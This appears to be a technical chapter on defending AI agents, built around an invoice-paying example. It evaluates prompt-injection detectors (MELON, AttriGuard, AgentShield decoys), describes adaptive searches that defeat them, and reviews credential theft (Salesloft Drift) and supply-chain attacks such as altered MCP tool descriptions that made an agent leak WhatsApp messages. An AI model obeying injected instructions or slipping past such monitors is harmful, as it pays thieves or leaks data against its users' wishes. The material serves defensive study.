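Logs can't always show why an agent did something. If the invoice agent pays an account listed in a bill, its tool-call log may look the same whether it was carrying out the clerk's request or following an instruction in the bill. A defender can learn more by changing the agent's situation. They can run the agent again with part of its context hidden or altered and see whether it makes the same call, or they can plant a fake tool or password that no legitimate task needs. Either change can produce a strong signal when ordinary logs contain a weak one or none.

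### Hiding the user's task

A successful injection makes an agent's next action depend less on what the user asked for. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, test for this by hiding the user's request and checking whether the agent makes the same call anyway. MELON works in four steps, which it repeats each time the agent has read new tool outputs:

1. It joins all the tool outputs so far into one text.
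2. It gives this text to the agent's model with a neutral task in place of the user's request. The neutral task is to summarise the text and follow any instructions in it.
3. It adds any tool calls that this masked run proposes to a list *H*, which it keeps until the task ends.
4. It compares each call *c* that the real run proposes with every call *h* in *H*.

MELON keeps the list because the real agent may finish the user's task before following an injected instruction, while the agent in the masked run, without the user's task, follows it immediately.

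For the comparison, MELON writes each call as a short text, and an embedding model turns the text into a vector φ. MELON raises an alarm if, for any pair of calls,

φ(*c*) · φ(*h*) / (|φ(*c*)| |φ(*h*)|) > 0.8

The left-hand side is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The text contains only the recipient and the amount for a payment, and only the recipients for an email, because the wording of a message can vary between runs.

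Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent to pay a supplier's latest bill, which contains a line telling AI assistants to pay a stranger first. If the agent obeys, the masked run should propose the same payment because it reads the same bill. The calls match, and MELON ends the run before the bank receives anything. If the agent ignores the line, the masked run still proposes to pay the stranger, but the real run pays the supplier, so the calls should differ and the task continues.

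### MELON's detection rates and false alarms

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with four types of attack. On average, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 16.06% to 0.24% with GPT-4o, from 15.78% to 0.95% with o3-mini, and from 28.50% to 1.27% with Llama-3.3-70B. MELON normally compares only the agent's tool calls. When it compared the whole response, including prose, the success rate of the strongest attacks on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

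In 48 of 66 attacks that MELON missed, the attacker's goal was to change the agent's answer, for example to persuade the user to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. In another ten, the real agent reused information it already had, while the masked run fetched it again.

MELON's false-positive rate with GPT-4o was 9.28%, or nine of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, although the paper's appendix lists only eight. When there was no attack, the agent completed 78 tasks without MELON and 66 with it, so false alarms may not account for the whole drop of 12.

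Zhu and colleagues argue that all the false alarms point to real risks, because the user had asked the agent to follow unverified instructions from outside. But one of these requests was to pay a bill, which is ordinary work for an invoice agent. The bill listed a car rental and asked for a bank transfer to a given account, and the masked run followed that request just as the real run did. Three of the eight listed false alarms came from the banking agent, which has only 16 tasks.

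The paper's title calls MELON a provable defence. The proof concerns a version that uses *n* different neutral tasks and averages their results. If harmless actions have an average score of μ and the threshold is *t* > μ, then

P(false alarm) ≤ exp(−2*n*(*t* − μ)²)

With 100 neutral tasks and a gap of 0.2 between *t* and μ, the limit is about 0.03%. A similar limit applies to missed attacks. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, and 100 runs of the same model on the same bill are likely to have many errors in common. This method would also require 100 extra runs at every step.

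### Weakening the text the agent has read

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, keep the user's request and weaken the influence of the tool outputs instead. Ideally, they would measure how much the outputs steer the agent towards a call *c*:

log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability of the call given the outputs as they are, and *p*₀(*c*) is its probability if the outputs could supply facts but not steer the agent. Model providers don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the agent a second time and checks whether it makes the call again.

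First, a small helper model rewrites each new tool output. It turns structured data into prose and commands into third-person statements, so an order to pay a stranger becomes a statement that the text contains that order. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary. The agent's model then receives the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and the rewritten outputs, and proposes the next tool call. Keeping the earlier actions fixed prevents the two runs from diverging for harmless reasons.

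A call survives if the second run proposes the same tool with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. AttriGuard blocks a call that does not survive and returns a warning, but lets the agent continue. In the example, the second run should still propose the payment to the supplier but not the payment to the stranger.

None of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard on the four models tested. Rewriting commands seems to matter most. When the helper model changed only the structured data, 12.17% of the strongest attacks on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded.

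He and colleagues give no false-positive rate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed more harmless tasks with AttriGuard than without it (67% against 58%), while with Llama-3.3-70B it completed fewer (54% against 60%). Llama's completion rate fell most on travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls. He and colleagues attribute this drop to false alarms, which become more likely with each extra call because the two runs have another chance to differ.

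Both methods roughly double the work of the agent's model. In He and colleagues' tests with Llama under attack, the model read about 23,000 tokens per task without a defence, and each task took 14 seconds; with MELON, it read 42,000 tokens and the task took 29 seconds; with AttriGuard, it read 45,000 tokens and the task took 41 seconds. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes a related method that leaves out one piece of context at a time, and limits the delay by running the model on these versions as a batch.

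### Tasks that follow a document's instructions

The two methods should err in opposite directions when the clerk takes the amount and payee from the bill. The table shows the outcomes their rules imply. Only the false alarm in the third row comes from a published run.

| Request and bill | MELON | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the supplier's account on file; the agent obeys a line to pay a stranger | Stops the run | Blocks the payment |
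| The same request and bill, but the agent ignores the line | No alarm | No alarm |
| Pay this bill as it says; the bill is honest | False alarm | Allows the payment |
| Pay this bill as it says; a thief has changed the account number | Stops the run | Allows the payment |

For the type of request in the last row, MELON's alarm barely distinguishes fraud from normal work, because an honest bill triggers it too. AttriGuard allows both payments because the clerk's request supports them. He and colleagues excluded tasks in which untrusted content fully determines the action that the attacker wants, so their 0% result doesn't cover the last row.

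Neither method checks what the author of a text is entitled to decide. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests that include this question. Under its rule, a biller may set the amount of its own bill, but a job applicant may not tell an agent to hire them. A company can apply the same idea with a rule like AgentArmor's, under which account numbers must come from the supplier file, not the bill.

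### Attackers who search for a way past

*AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the test environment, warns that it is easy to build a defence that stops one specific attack but is not robust. MELON illustrates the problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated search for effective injections succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B, even without any information about the defence. The search happened to find texts that triggered the malicious call only in the real run. With full knowledge of MELON, it succeeded in 95% of cases.

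He et al. ran a similar search on 61 AgentDojo cases, with up to 200 attempts per case. With Gemini, 82% of the attacks on MELON succeeded, compared with 6.6% (four cases) on AttriGuard. Raising the limit to 500 attempts increased the success rate against MELON to 90% and left the rate against AttriGuard unchanged. With Llama, six attacks on AttriGuard succeeded. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard tried to make the agent open one particular website, an action that could pass for a useful step in the user's task.

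AttriGuard's result is promising, but the same researchers designed the defence and adapted the attack, and their sample left out the delegated tasks. Other researchers have already reported worse results for MELON than the original ones. In He and colleagues' comparison, an average of 10.46% of fixed attacks succeeded against MELON with Llama, although the mix of attacks differed from the original one. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports that no attacks of one type succeeded against MELON on GPT-4o, but that the agent completed only 18% of its users' tasks. In MetaPI's tests on three newer sets of tasks, no defence, including MELON, was consistently both secure and useful.

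### Fake tools and fake credentials

Decoys are an old idea in computer security. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes honeypots, which are systems with no real use, so any interaction with them is suspicious. It also describes honeywords, which are fake passwords that, when someone tries one, reveal that a password file has been stolen. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky) uses decoys against AI agents that attack a network. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) places decoys among the tools of a company's own agent to reveal that an outsider has hijacked it.

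AgentShield adds three fake tools to the agent's tool list. Their names and descriptions suggest data theft or administrator access, but they only return an error. AgentShield also plants five fake credentials, such as an API key and an administrator password, and checks whether any of them appears in the arguments of a tool call. These checks take less than 50 milliseconds per call and need no extra model.

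A decoy tool can be an excellent signal of some attacks, but it won't detect attacks that use only the agent's real tools. An injected instruction to export all the company's supplier data might lead the invoice agent to call the fake export tool, which triggers an alarm. If the instruction is to pay a stranger, the agent will use the real payment tool and won't trigger the decoy alarm.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector with five fake tools and gives its precision as 100%, on the assumption that no harmless request should lead an agent to call them. But agents make mistakes. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, saw agents under attack call tools that did not exist. Rassul and Rashid reduce the risk of mistaken calls by giving their fake tools obviously malicious names, but such names also make the decoys easier for an attacker to recognise. Attackers can recognise honeypots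 too. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt contained clues, and in 19% without them.

### The permitted-value list

AgentShield's third check is a list of permitted values. Transfers may go only to known account numbers, emails only to approved domains, and web requests only to approved addresses. This list is not a decoy, because legitimate calls have to pass it too. It would catch the invoice agent's payment to a stranger if the stranger's account is not on the list.

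Rassul and Rashid ran 512 attacks on each of four models. The table shows the share of runs with an alarm and how often each check fired.

| Model | Runs with an alarm | Fake tools | Permitted-value list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 |

The list fired 458 times and the fake tools 82 times, so most of AgentShield's detections came from an ordinary rule. The fake credentials caught some attacks designed to steal credentials, but they never fired in these tests because the agents did not browse the files that contained them. The counts are also incomplete, since a 35.6% alarm rate over 512 runs for GPT-4o-mini means 182 alarms, but the list and the fake tools fired only 135 times in total.

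A list of this kind needs constant maintenance. If 2% of a company's legitimate bills come from suppliers not yet on the list, those bills will be flagged however well the rest of the system works. Someone has to verify each new account before adding it, because a thief who gets an account onto the list can receive payments without triggering an alarm. Like a list of permitted hosts, this list also misses attacks that involve only approved entries, such as a harmful message to an approved contact.

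### Detection on successful attacks only

AgentShield's alarm rates look low because the models refused many of the attacks. Rassul and Rashid therefore also count only the attacks that the agent obeyed. By this measure, AgentShield caught 117 of 129 on GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. The two kinds of rate are related:

P(alarm | attempt) = P(alarm | success) × P(success | attempt) + P(alarm | failure) × P(failure | attempt)

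With GPT-4o-mini, AgentShield flagged 117 of the 129 successful attacks and 65 of the 383 failed ones (17%). In total, it flagged 182 of the 512 attempts and missed almost two thirds.

The paper counts successes inconsistently, which makes its headline rates less convincing. In its comparison with another defence, only 10.0% of attacks on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded, about 51 of 512, and none succeeded on GPT-5-mini. These results do not match the counts of 129 and 125 successes. Perhaps the higher counts include any run in which the agent made a suspicious call, even if the attacker's goal failed. The detector's score would then depend partly on its own criteria for suspicious calls, and rates near 100% would be unsurprising.

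The attacks were also fairly weak. Rassul and Rashid wrote them by hand, and they note that current models refuse many older injection phrases. They tried to repeat the test on InjecAgent, but fewer than 1% of its attacks succeeded, too few to measure detection.

### False alarms and adaptive attacks

AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.79% for the false-positive rate. But these runs were five repeats of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, all with GPT-4o-mini. Counting each task only once raises the upper limit to 3.8% with the same formula. The paper's results table also shows 0 of 485 for the other three models, but according to a footnote, nobody had tested them for false alarms.

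Rassul and Rashid then wrote 48 attacks for an attacker who knows something about AgentShield, ranging from only that it exists to the full details of all three checks. They planned 1,728 runs across the four models and reported results for 1,722.

| Model | Runs | Successful attacks | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 429 | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 429 | 0 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 432 | 17 | 12 | 5 |
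| DeepSeek-V3 | 432 | 24 | 22 | 2 |

AgentShield missed seven of 84 successful attacks (8.3%) across all four models. Llama sometimes added spaces to account numbers, which defeated the list's exact matching, and DeepSeek put stolen credentials in a field that the list did not cover. Both gaps in the list are easy to close. The paper's text wrongly describes all 1,728 runs as attempts on commercial models with no evasions. Only the first two models are commercial, and the evidence of no evasions on them consists of 43 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini.

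Rassul and Rashid also report that agents called the fake tools 87 times despite warnings that they were traps, but 87 is the total for all the adaptive runs. One of the published examples also asks the agent to run a fake tool by name, which an attacker who knew about the decoys would be unlikely to do. The tests used fixed texts, whereas the attack that broke MELON used feedback and hundreds of attempts, so they provide little evidence of how well AgentShield would withstand a similar search.

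## Checking credentials and API use

A thief who uses the invoice agent's stolen token from another computer leaves no trace in the agent's own records. But the requests still have to reach the accounting system or the bank, and those services record who called them, when and from where.

### The checks on one request

Suppose the invoice agent asks the accounting system for a supplier's account number. The request carries an access token, which an authorization server issued to the agent earlier. Many tokens are signed lists of claims. For such a token τ, the API accepts a request for operation *a* at time *t* only if

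signature(τ) is valid ∧ issuer(τ) ∈ *I* ∧ *t* < expiry(τ) ∧ this API ∈ audience(τ) ∧ required(*a*) ⊆ scope(τ)

Here *I* is the set of issuers that the API trusts. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the claims. The audience is the service the token is meant for, and the scope is the set of permissions it grants, such as reading supplier records.

The API then checks whether the particular action is allowed. For example, a token may allow payments in general, but the bank refuses any above the agent's limit.

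When a check fails, the API can log the time, the source address, the client program, the requested operation and the reason for the refusal. The reason matters because several kinds of failure produce the same response code.

| Failed check | Usual code | Harmless cause | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token | 401 | A new client's first request | Someone looking for open interfaces |
| Signature or issuer | 401 | The issuer has just changed its keys | A forged token |
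| Expiry | 401 | The agent has not renewed its token | An old stolen token |
| Audience | 401 | A configuration mistake | A token stolen from another service |
| Scope | 403 | A new task needs more permissions | A thief or hijacked agent trying other operations |
| Particular action | 403 | An unusually large bill | An attempt to exceed the agent's limits |

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

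The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), revised on 28 July, sets the rules for MCP servers that agents reach over the web, though authorization is optional in MCP. A server that runs as a local program normally takes its credentials from its environment instead.

A server that follows the rules must validate every access token, reject any token issued for a different service, and answer an invalid or expired one with a 401. The client must name the server it wants to use when it asks for a token, then send the token with every request. If the authorization server's reply names an issuer, the client must also check that it matches the issuer it expected. This check protects the client while it obtains a token, and is separate from the server's later check of the token.

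WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, warns that many developers still omit the audience check. Without it, a service may accept a token stolen from another service instead of refusing it and logging the attempt.

Refusals also occur in normal use. A new Model Context Protocol (MCP) client typically starts with a request without a token, and the 401 response indicates where to get one. A 403 response can list the missing permissions so the client can request them. A single refusal is therefore a weak signal. Repeated refusals are a stronger one, because under MCP a client should retry only a few times before treating a refusal as permanent.

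The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that attackers can take tokens from a server's logs and use them to make requests that look legitimate. To prevent this, a server can log an identifier or a one-way hash of each token instead of the token itself, which still lets an investigator connect requests made with the same token.

Token checks reveal little about the main forms of API exploitation, so a defender has to look at other records.

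| Case | Result of the token checks | Other records that may be unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | The attacker may avoid them | Malformed requests, errors, unexpected processes |
| Stolen credential | Passed | A new address, client, volume or pattern of queries |
| Manipulated agent using its own access | Passed | Actions that do not fit the task |

### Exploited flaws and the Langflow case

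Agent software has many ordinary programming flaws. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 code-execution flaws in 11 agent frameworks and demonstrated working attacks.

Langflow, an open-source program for building agents, had one such flaw, CVE-2025-3248. One of its API functions checks users' code. In versions before 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could call this function without logging in and run their own code on the server. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

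The function did not require a token, so an attack on it would not have caused a failed login. The web server's log could still show a call to the function from an unknown address, and a system-call monitor could show Langflow starting a program it does not normally use. Failed attempts may also leave errors, but a successful one can return an ordinary response. CISA's entry confirms that attackers used the flaw, but it does not include any victim's logs or how long an attack went unnoticed.

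### The theft of the Salesloft Drift tokens

The best-documented case of stolen agent credentials began with Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. Thieves stole these tokens and used them to copy the customers' data. Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates it from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

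One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), which reconstructed the thief's actions from logs. All times are in UTC.

| August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9th, 11:51 | The thief tries to verify a Cloudflare token with a tool that searches for secrets, and the request fails |
| 12th, 22:14 | The thief logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with Drift's credential and lists the types of data in it |
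| 13th, 19:33 | A broad query of the support cases returns one of the first large responses |
| 14th | The thief counts accounts, contacts and users, and looks up the limits on API use |
| 16th, 19:28 | The thief counts the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11 | The thief logs in from a new address and starts a bulk export of the text of the cases |
| 17th, 11:15 | The export finishes after just over three minutes, and the thief deletes the job 24 seconds later |
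| 20th | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23rd | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

Cloudflare began responding only when it received that notice, 11 days after the first login and six days after the export. The thief had explored the account for more than four days before taking the data, leaving several records that look suspicious in hindsight. The logins came from rented cloud servers, and the client names included general-purpose scripting tools. An integration built for one job also has little reason to list every type of data it can reach. Google's list of addresses used in the campaign includes many that belong to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

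Deleting the job removed the main evidence, but other logs survived, though some were not easy for victims to obtain. Larsen and colleagues advised affected companies to open a support case with Salesforce to get the exact queries. Cloudflare now recommends alerts for large exports and logins from unfamiliar places, and acknowledges that logs of traffic between two outside services can be hard to collect. Neither account estimates how often such alerts would fire without an attack. A false alarm might occur, for example, when an integration's address changes because its maker moves to different servers.

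The stolen text contained more credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in it and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them.

### Tying a token to an address or a client

The same thieves failed at Okta, which makes login software. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports attempts to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account from an IP address outside the range Okta permits. The restriction blocked these attempts, and Okta found them when it searched its logs after hearing of the thefts at Salesloft. The report mentions no earlier alarm. The use of a valid token from a forbidden address is a strong sign of an attack, and a company can easily monitor for it.

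According to CyberScoop, many companies avoid such restrictions because someone has to set them up by hand with help from every supplier involved. Okta adds that many online services do not offer them. They also work less well when an agent runs on a large cloud service and the agent's owner permits the service's whole address range. The thief's first address at Cloudflare belonged to Amazon's cloud, so permitting Amazon's whole range could have let the thief through.

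A token can also be tied to a cryptographic key held by the client, in a scheme called DPoP. The client proves with each request that it has the key, and the API refuses a copied token that arrives without valid proof. DPoP would not stop a thief who steals both the token and the key, which could happen if the thief breaks into a company that stores both.

Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes a later theft similar to the Drift one. In late October 2025, attackers took valid tokens from Gainsight, another service that connects to Salesforce.

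### Request rates

An unusual number of requests can reveal a stolen token even if each request looks normal. Suppose the invoice agent sends the accounting system an average of 20 requests an hour. If they arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A count of *n* is then

*z* = (*n* − 20) / √20

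standard deviations from the average. An hour with 400 requests has a *z* of 85 and stands out at once. An hour with 22 has a *z* of only 0.45, and about 36% of normal hours have at least that many.

A thief who adds two requests an hour therefore can't be detected from a single hour, but the excess accumulates. Over *h* hours, the thief adds 2*h* requests while the standard deviation grows only to √(20*h*), so the expected *z* is 0.45√*h*. It reaches 3 after 45 hours, by which time the thief has made 90 requests and may not need any more.

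Real requests are less regular than this, because an agent makes several for each task. If the agent handles an average of four bills an hour and makes five requests for each, the average is still 20 requests an hour, but the standard deviation rises from 4.5 to 10. An alarm set at 35 requests would go off in about 0.15% of normal hours under the Poisson model, but in 11% when requests come in groups of five. For an agent that runs day and night, that means about 970 false alarms a year instead of 13. The hour with 400 requests would stand out in either case.

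Counting the records returned would have worked much better at Cloudflare than counting requests, which would have helped little because the thief exported the support cases with a single bulk job. The thief had also looked up the API's limits beforehand, and Cloudflare believes this was to stay within them and avoid detection.

### Model usage and cost

Model providers bill by the amount of text a model reads and writes, measured in tokens (pieces of text, not credentials). The cost of a task is

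*C* = *p*<sub>in</sub>*T*<sub>in</sub> + *p*<sub>out</sub>*T*<sub>out</sub>

where *T* is the number of tokens read or written and *p* is the price of each. Some attackers aim to increase this bill, which Dehghantanha calls "Denial of Cash". They may, for example, trap an agent in a loop or make it write very long answers.

Token usage per completed task is more informative than total usage. If the invoice agent normally uses 25,000 tokens per bill, processing twice as many bills should double the total but leave the average near 25,000. If someone steals the agent's API key and uses it for their own work, the total rises without any extra bills, so the average rises too. A long, difficult bill can also raise the average, so an alarm would need to allow for that.

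Model token use is a poor signal of theft through the agent's tools, because paying a stranger uses about as many tokens as paying a supplier. A thief who uses the agent's bank credential from another computer uses none of the agent's model tokens, but a company can check for this by comparing the bank's log with the agent's. Every request in the bank's log should have a matching tool call in the agent's log, so a payment without one suggests that someone else has the credential. Customers of a service like Drift may have neither log.

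### Agent identities, short-lived tokens and delegation

If the invoice agent logs in with the clerk's account, the bank's log doesn't show whether the agent or the clerk made a payment. Giving each agent its own identity solves this and gives each one a narrower baseline. Suppose 25 agents share one account and each makes an average of 20 independent requests an hour. The account then averages 500 requests an hour, with a standard deviation of 22. If one agent jumps from 20 requests to 60, the shared total rises by only 1.8 standard deviations, while the agent's own count is 8.9 standard deviations above its average.

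Access tokens that expire quickly give a thief less time to use them, and an attempt to use an expired token from an unknown address is evidence of theft. But an agent often holds a refresh token too, which it exchanges for new access tokens. The Drift thieves also took refresh tokens, so short-lived access tokens alone would not have kept them out.

Replacing the refresh token every time it is used helps detect theft. If a thief and the agent both have the same token, whoever uses it second presents a token that is no longer valid, which reveals that there are two copies. The Model Context Protocol requires this rotation for clients that cannot keep a secret, such as programs on a user's own computer.

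Narrow permissions block some attempts at misuse and leave a record of them. If the invoice agent's token does not allow bulk exports, a thief who tries one gets a 403 error instead of the data. A company has to know what the agent needs before it can set such limits, and permissions that are too narrow will also block legitimate work.

A record of delegation names the person for whom the agent acts, which is important when a request passes through several services. For example, an MCP server must not forward the agent's token to a bank and has to use a separate one, so the bank may see only the MCP server unless it receives further information. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents declare their own identity, the person they represent and their purpose in every web request. A plain declaration helps to sort honest traffic, but a thief can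 copy it, so it would have to be signed or otherwise verifiable to be useful as evidence of theft.

Like system-call records, even perfect credential and API records cannot show whether the person wanted an action. If a line injected into a bill makes the invoice agent pay a stranger, the bank sees the right agent, a fresh token, permission to make payments and a true statement that the clerk delegated the task. A token limited to one payee and one amount would stop the payment, but only if those details came from a source other than that bill.

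### Verifying behaviour as well as identity

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in high-performance computing, where many researchers share a cluster of powerful machines. An agent there runs with its user's credentials and can often read data from all the user's projects. If a prompt injection hijacks the agent, it still passes every identity check and can send data out inside its normal encrypted requests to its language model.

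Their system, AEGIS, therefore checks what the agent does. They call this behavioural attestation, because each machine regularly produces signed evidence of the agent's actions. It works as follows:

1. A profile lists the files, network addresses and tools that the task requires, along with limits on running time and data volume. A person can write it, start from a template or have a language model infer it from the task description.
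2. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job, so that an attacker can't replace it with a more permissive one.
3. An eBPF monitor like those that watch for malicious skills records the agent's system calls and sends a signed report to a central verifier, by default every second.
4. The verifier compares the report with the profile. It also looks for one agent writing to a file that another agent soon reads, which may mean that they are passing data between them.
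5. Depending on the violation, AEGIS slows the agent down, cuts off its access to files, suspends its job, or ends the job and revokes its credentials.

Li and colleagues tested this on one machine with four attacks. Three were injections, which came from a shared file, a temporary folder used by another person's job, and a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents cooperated to move data out. They ran each attack three times, and AEGIS detected all 12 runs with a median delay of about half a second. The delay depends mostly on how often reports are sent, because the attacks began midway between two reports. With a report every 10 seconds, the delay rose to 5 seconds. In the typical run of each attack, between 50 and 519 bytes left the machine before detection, which is enough for a password or an access key.

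In a separate simulation, AEGIS again caught all four attacks when an optional layer that searches for known injection phrases was turned on. With that layer off, as it is by default, AEGIS caught three. Removing any one of the other specialised checks also let exactly one attack through, and a profile that only restricted file paths caught none. Such a close match between checks and attacks suggests that the attacks were designed with the checks in mind. Four attacks are also too few to predict how well AEGIS would handle a new one.

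AEGIS raised no alarms in six harmless workflows with a total of 42 actions. Even if the actions were independent, the false-positive rate per action could be as high as 6.9% at 95% confidence. Counting each workflow as one case raises the upper limit to 39%.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that an action the profile fails to restrict does not count as a violation. An agent could stay within every limit while reading a permitted file and putting a small part of it into a request to its language model, and this route is what makes hijacked agents hard to spot on a cluster. A profile of files, addresses and tools would also let the invoice agent pay a thief instead of a supplier, because AEGIS's monitor does not record the payee's account number.

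## Checking signatures, provenance and content in the supply chain

The bank's checks can't detect a compromised PDF reader that swaps account numbers, because the payment still comes from the right agent. The company's best chance of catching the malicious update is to check the component itself before the agent loads it.

### What an agent loads

| Component | Example for the invoice agent | What a malicious version could do |
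|---|---|---|
| Package | The PDF reader | Change text, or steal credentials from the machine |
| Local MCP server | A program that connects the agent to the accounting system | The same, or return false data |
| Remote MCP server | A currency converter on its maker's computers | Return false data or injected instructions |
| Tool description | A sentence saying what the converter does | Steer the model before it calls any tool |
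| Skill | Written steps for handling a bill, with a script | Tell the agent to send data out |
| Model file | An open model that the company hosts | Behave normally until a trigger appears |

Most of these arrive as files, which the company can examine before use. With a remote server, the company sees only the tool descriptions and outputs, because the code stays on someone else's computer.

### A signature check, step by step

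A signature check shows whether a file is exactly what a particular publisher signed. Suppose the maker of the PDF reader signs each release with Sigstore, an open-source signing system.

1. The maker's software computes the file's hash, *h* = *H*(*f*), a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common hash function, it is 256 bits long, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash.
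2. The software creates a private key *sk* and a matching public key *pk*. The maker logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties *pk* to that identity for a few minutes.
3. The software signs the hash, which gives σ = Sign(*sk*, *h*).
4. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log, which anyone can read and which only grows.

A company that downloads a file *f*′ should accept it only if

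Verify(*pk*, *H*(*f*′), σ) = true ∧ identity(*pk*) = expected publisher ∧ the signature is in the log

The left-hand condition fails if even one character of the file has changed. The log records when the maker signed, which a company needs to know because the certificate expires quickly. The log stores its entries in a tree of hashes, so proving that an entry is present takes only about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* entries, or about 30 for a billion. Publishers can also find signatures that someone else made in their name, but only if they search the log for them.

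Checking the signer's identity is easy to neglect. Anyone can sign a file, so a valid signature may belong to the wrong publisher, such as an attacker who registers a package whose name differs from a popular one by a single letter.

The model-signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) applies the same procedure to model files. A large model can consist of many files, so the project hashes each one and signs the list of hashes. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the model since its publisher signed it, but a model with a backdoor that the publisher trained into the weights would still pass the check.

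These controls are fairly new even for ordinary software. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* dates npm's current signatures to July 2022 and the general release of its Sigstore provenance to October 2023. Many MCP servers are packages on npm or PyPI, the main Python registry, so the registries' controls cover them. The article's claim that the AI agent ecosystem has none of these controls is therefore too strong, though it is closer to the truth for skills that people copy from a website and for remote servers.

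### Provenance and the TanStack packages

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a component. It contains the hash of the component's file, so a company can check that the statement belongs to that file. The company can then compare the repository and build workflow named in the statement with the ones it expects. SLSA, a framework for supply-chain security, grades build processes by how hard they are to tamper with.

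Provenance helps when an attacker steals a publishing token and uploads a file from their own computer. The upload lacks a valid attestation from the project's build system, which is a strong signal if every earlier release had one but a weak signal if none did.

An attacker who takes over the build can get a genuine attestation for a malicious package. SLSA (2026) describes an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in which the attacker got malicious code to run inside the repository and contaminate stored files that the release workflow later used. The code then took the workflow's short-lived publishing token from memory and published directly to npm. The resulting 84 malicious packages had attestations that named the correct repository and workflow.

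VentureBeat reports that the packages carried valid provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3, and that no one had phished a maintainer's password. Level 3 is supposed to prevent one build from influencing another, for instance through a shared store of files, so the build seems to have been less isolated than its label indicated. Two days later, OpenAI confirmed that the attackers had reached two employees' devices and taken credentials from its internal code repositories. The provenance correctly identified the workflow that published the packages, but a company that checked only provenance would have installed them.

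### Pinning a component's hash

Pinning checks whether a component is the same one the company accepted earlier. For packages, the usual method is a lock file, which lists each package's exact version and hash. The installer refuses a file with a different hash, even if the version number matches and the signature is valid. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that the common command pip freeze records versions but no hashes, so its output is not a lock file.

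A pin works only if the program that loads the component enforces it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini) that let an attacker swap a trusted plugin for a malicious one despite hash pinning. The marketplaces that distribute the plugins could not fix the flaw, so users had to update their agents. AIR sells scanners for agent add-ons, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

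A company can pin tool descriptions in the same way. When someone approves a tool, the harness stores

*d*₀ = *H*(name ‖ description ‖ parameters)

where ‖ means joining the texts. Each time the server lists its tools, the harness computes the hash again and holds the tool back if the result differs from *d*₀.

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack in which a malicious MCP server first offered a harmless tool. After the user approved it, the server changed the tool's description to include instructions that made the agent leak the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, legitimate server. The user had seen only the original description. Comparing the new description with a stored hash of the original would have detected the change.

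Correcting a spelling mistake in a description also changes its hash, so a mismatch proves only that the description has changed. Someone still has to read the new version to find out whether the change is harmful. If a server's maker edits its descriptions every week, the person who approves the edits may soon stop reading them. Showing only the differences helps, as does putting the fields in a standard order before hashing so that reordering them doesn't raise an alarm.

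Permissions can also outlast the circumstances in which a user granted them. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports a test by the security vendor Ox Security on Claude Code with an older model, Haiku 3.5. A malicious server requested a harmless file, and the user chose to always allow such requests. The server then requested a file of secrets and got it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that the permission works as documented. Pinning the tool's description would not have helped, because the description need not have changed.

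### Scanning code and written instructions

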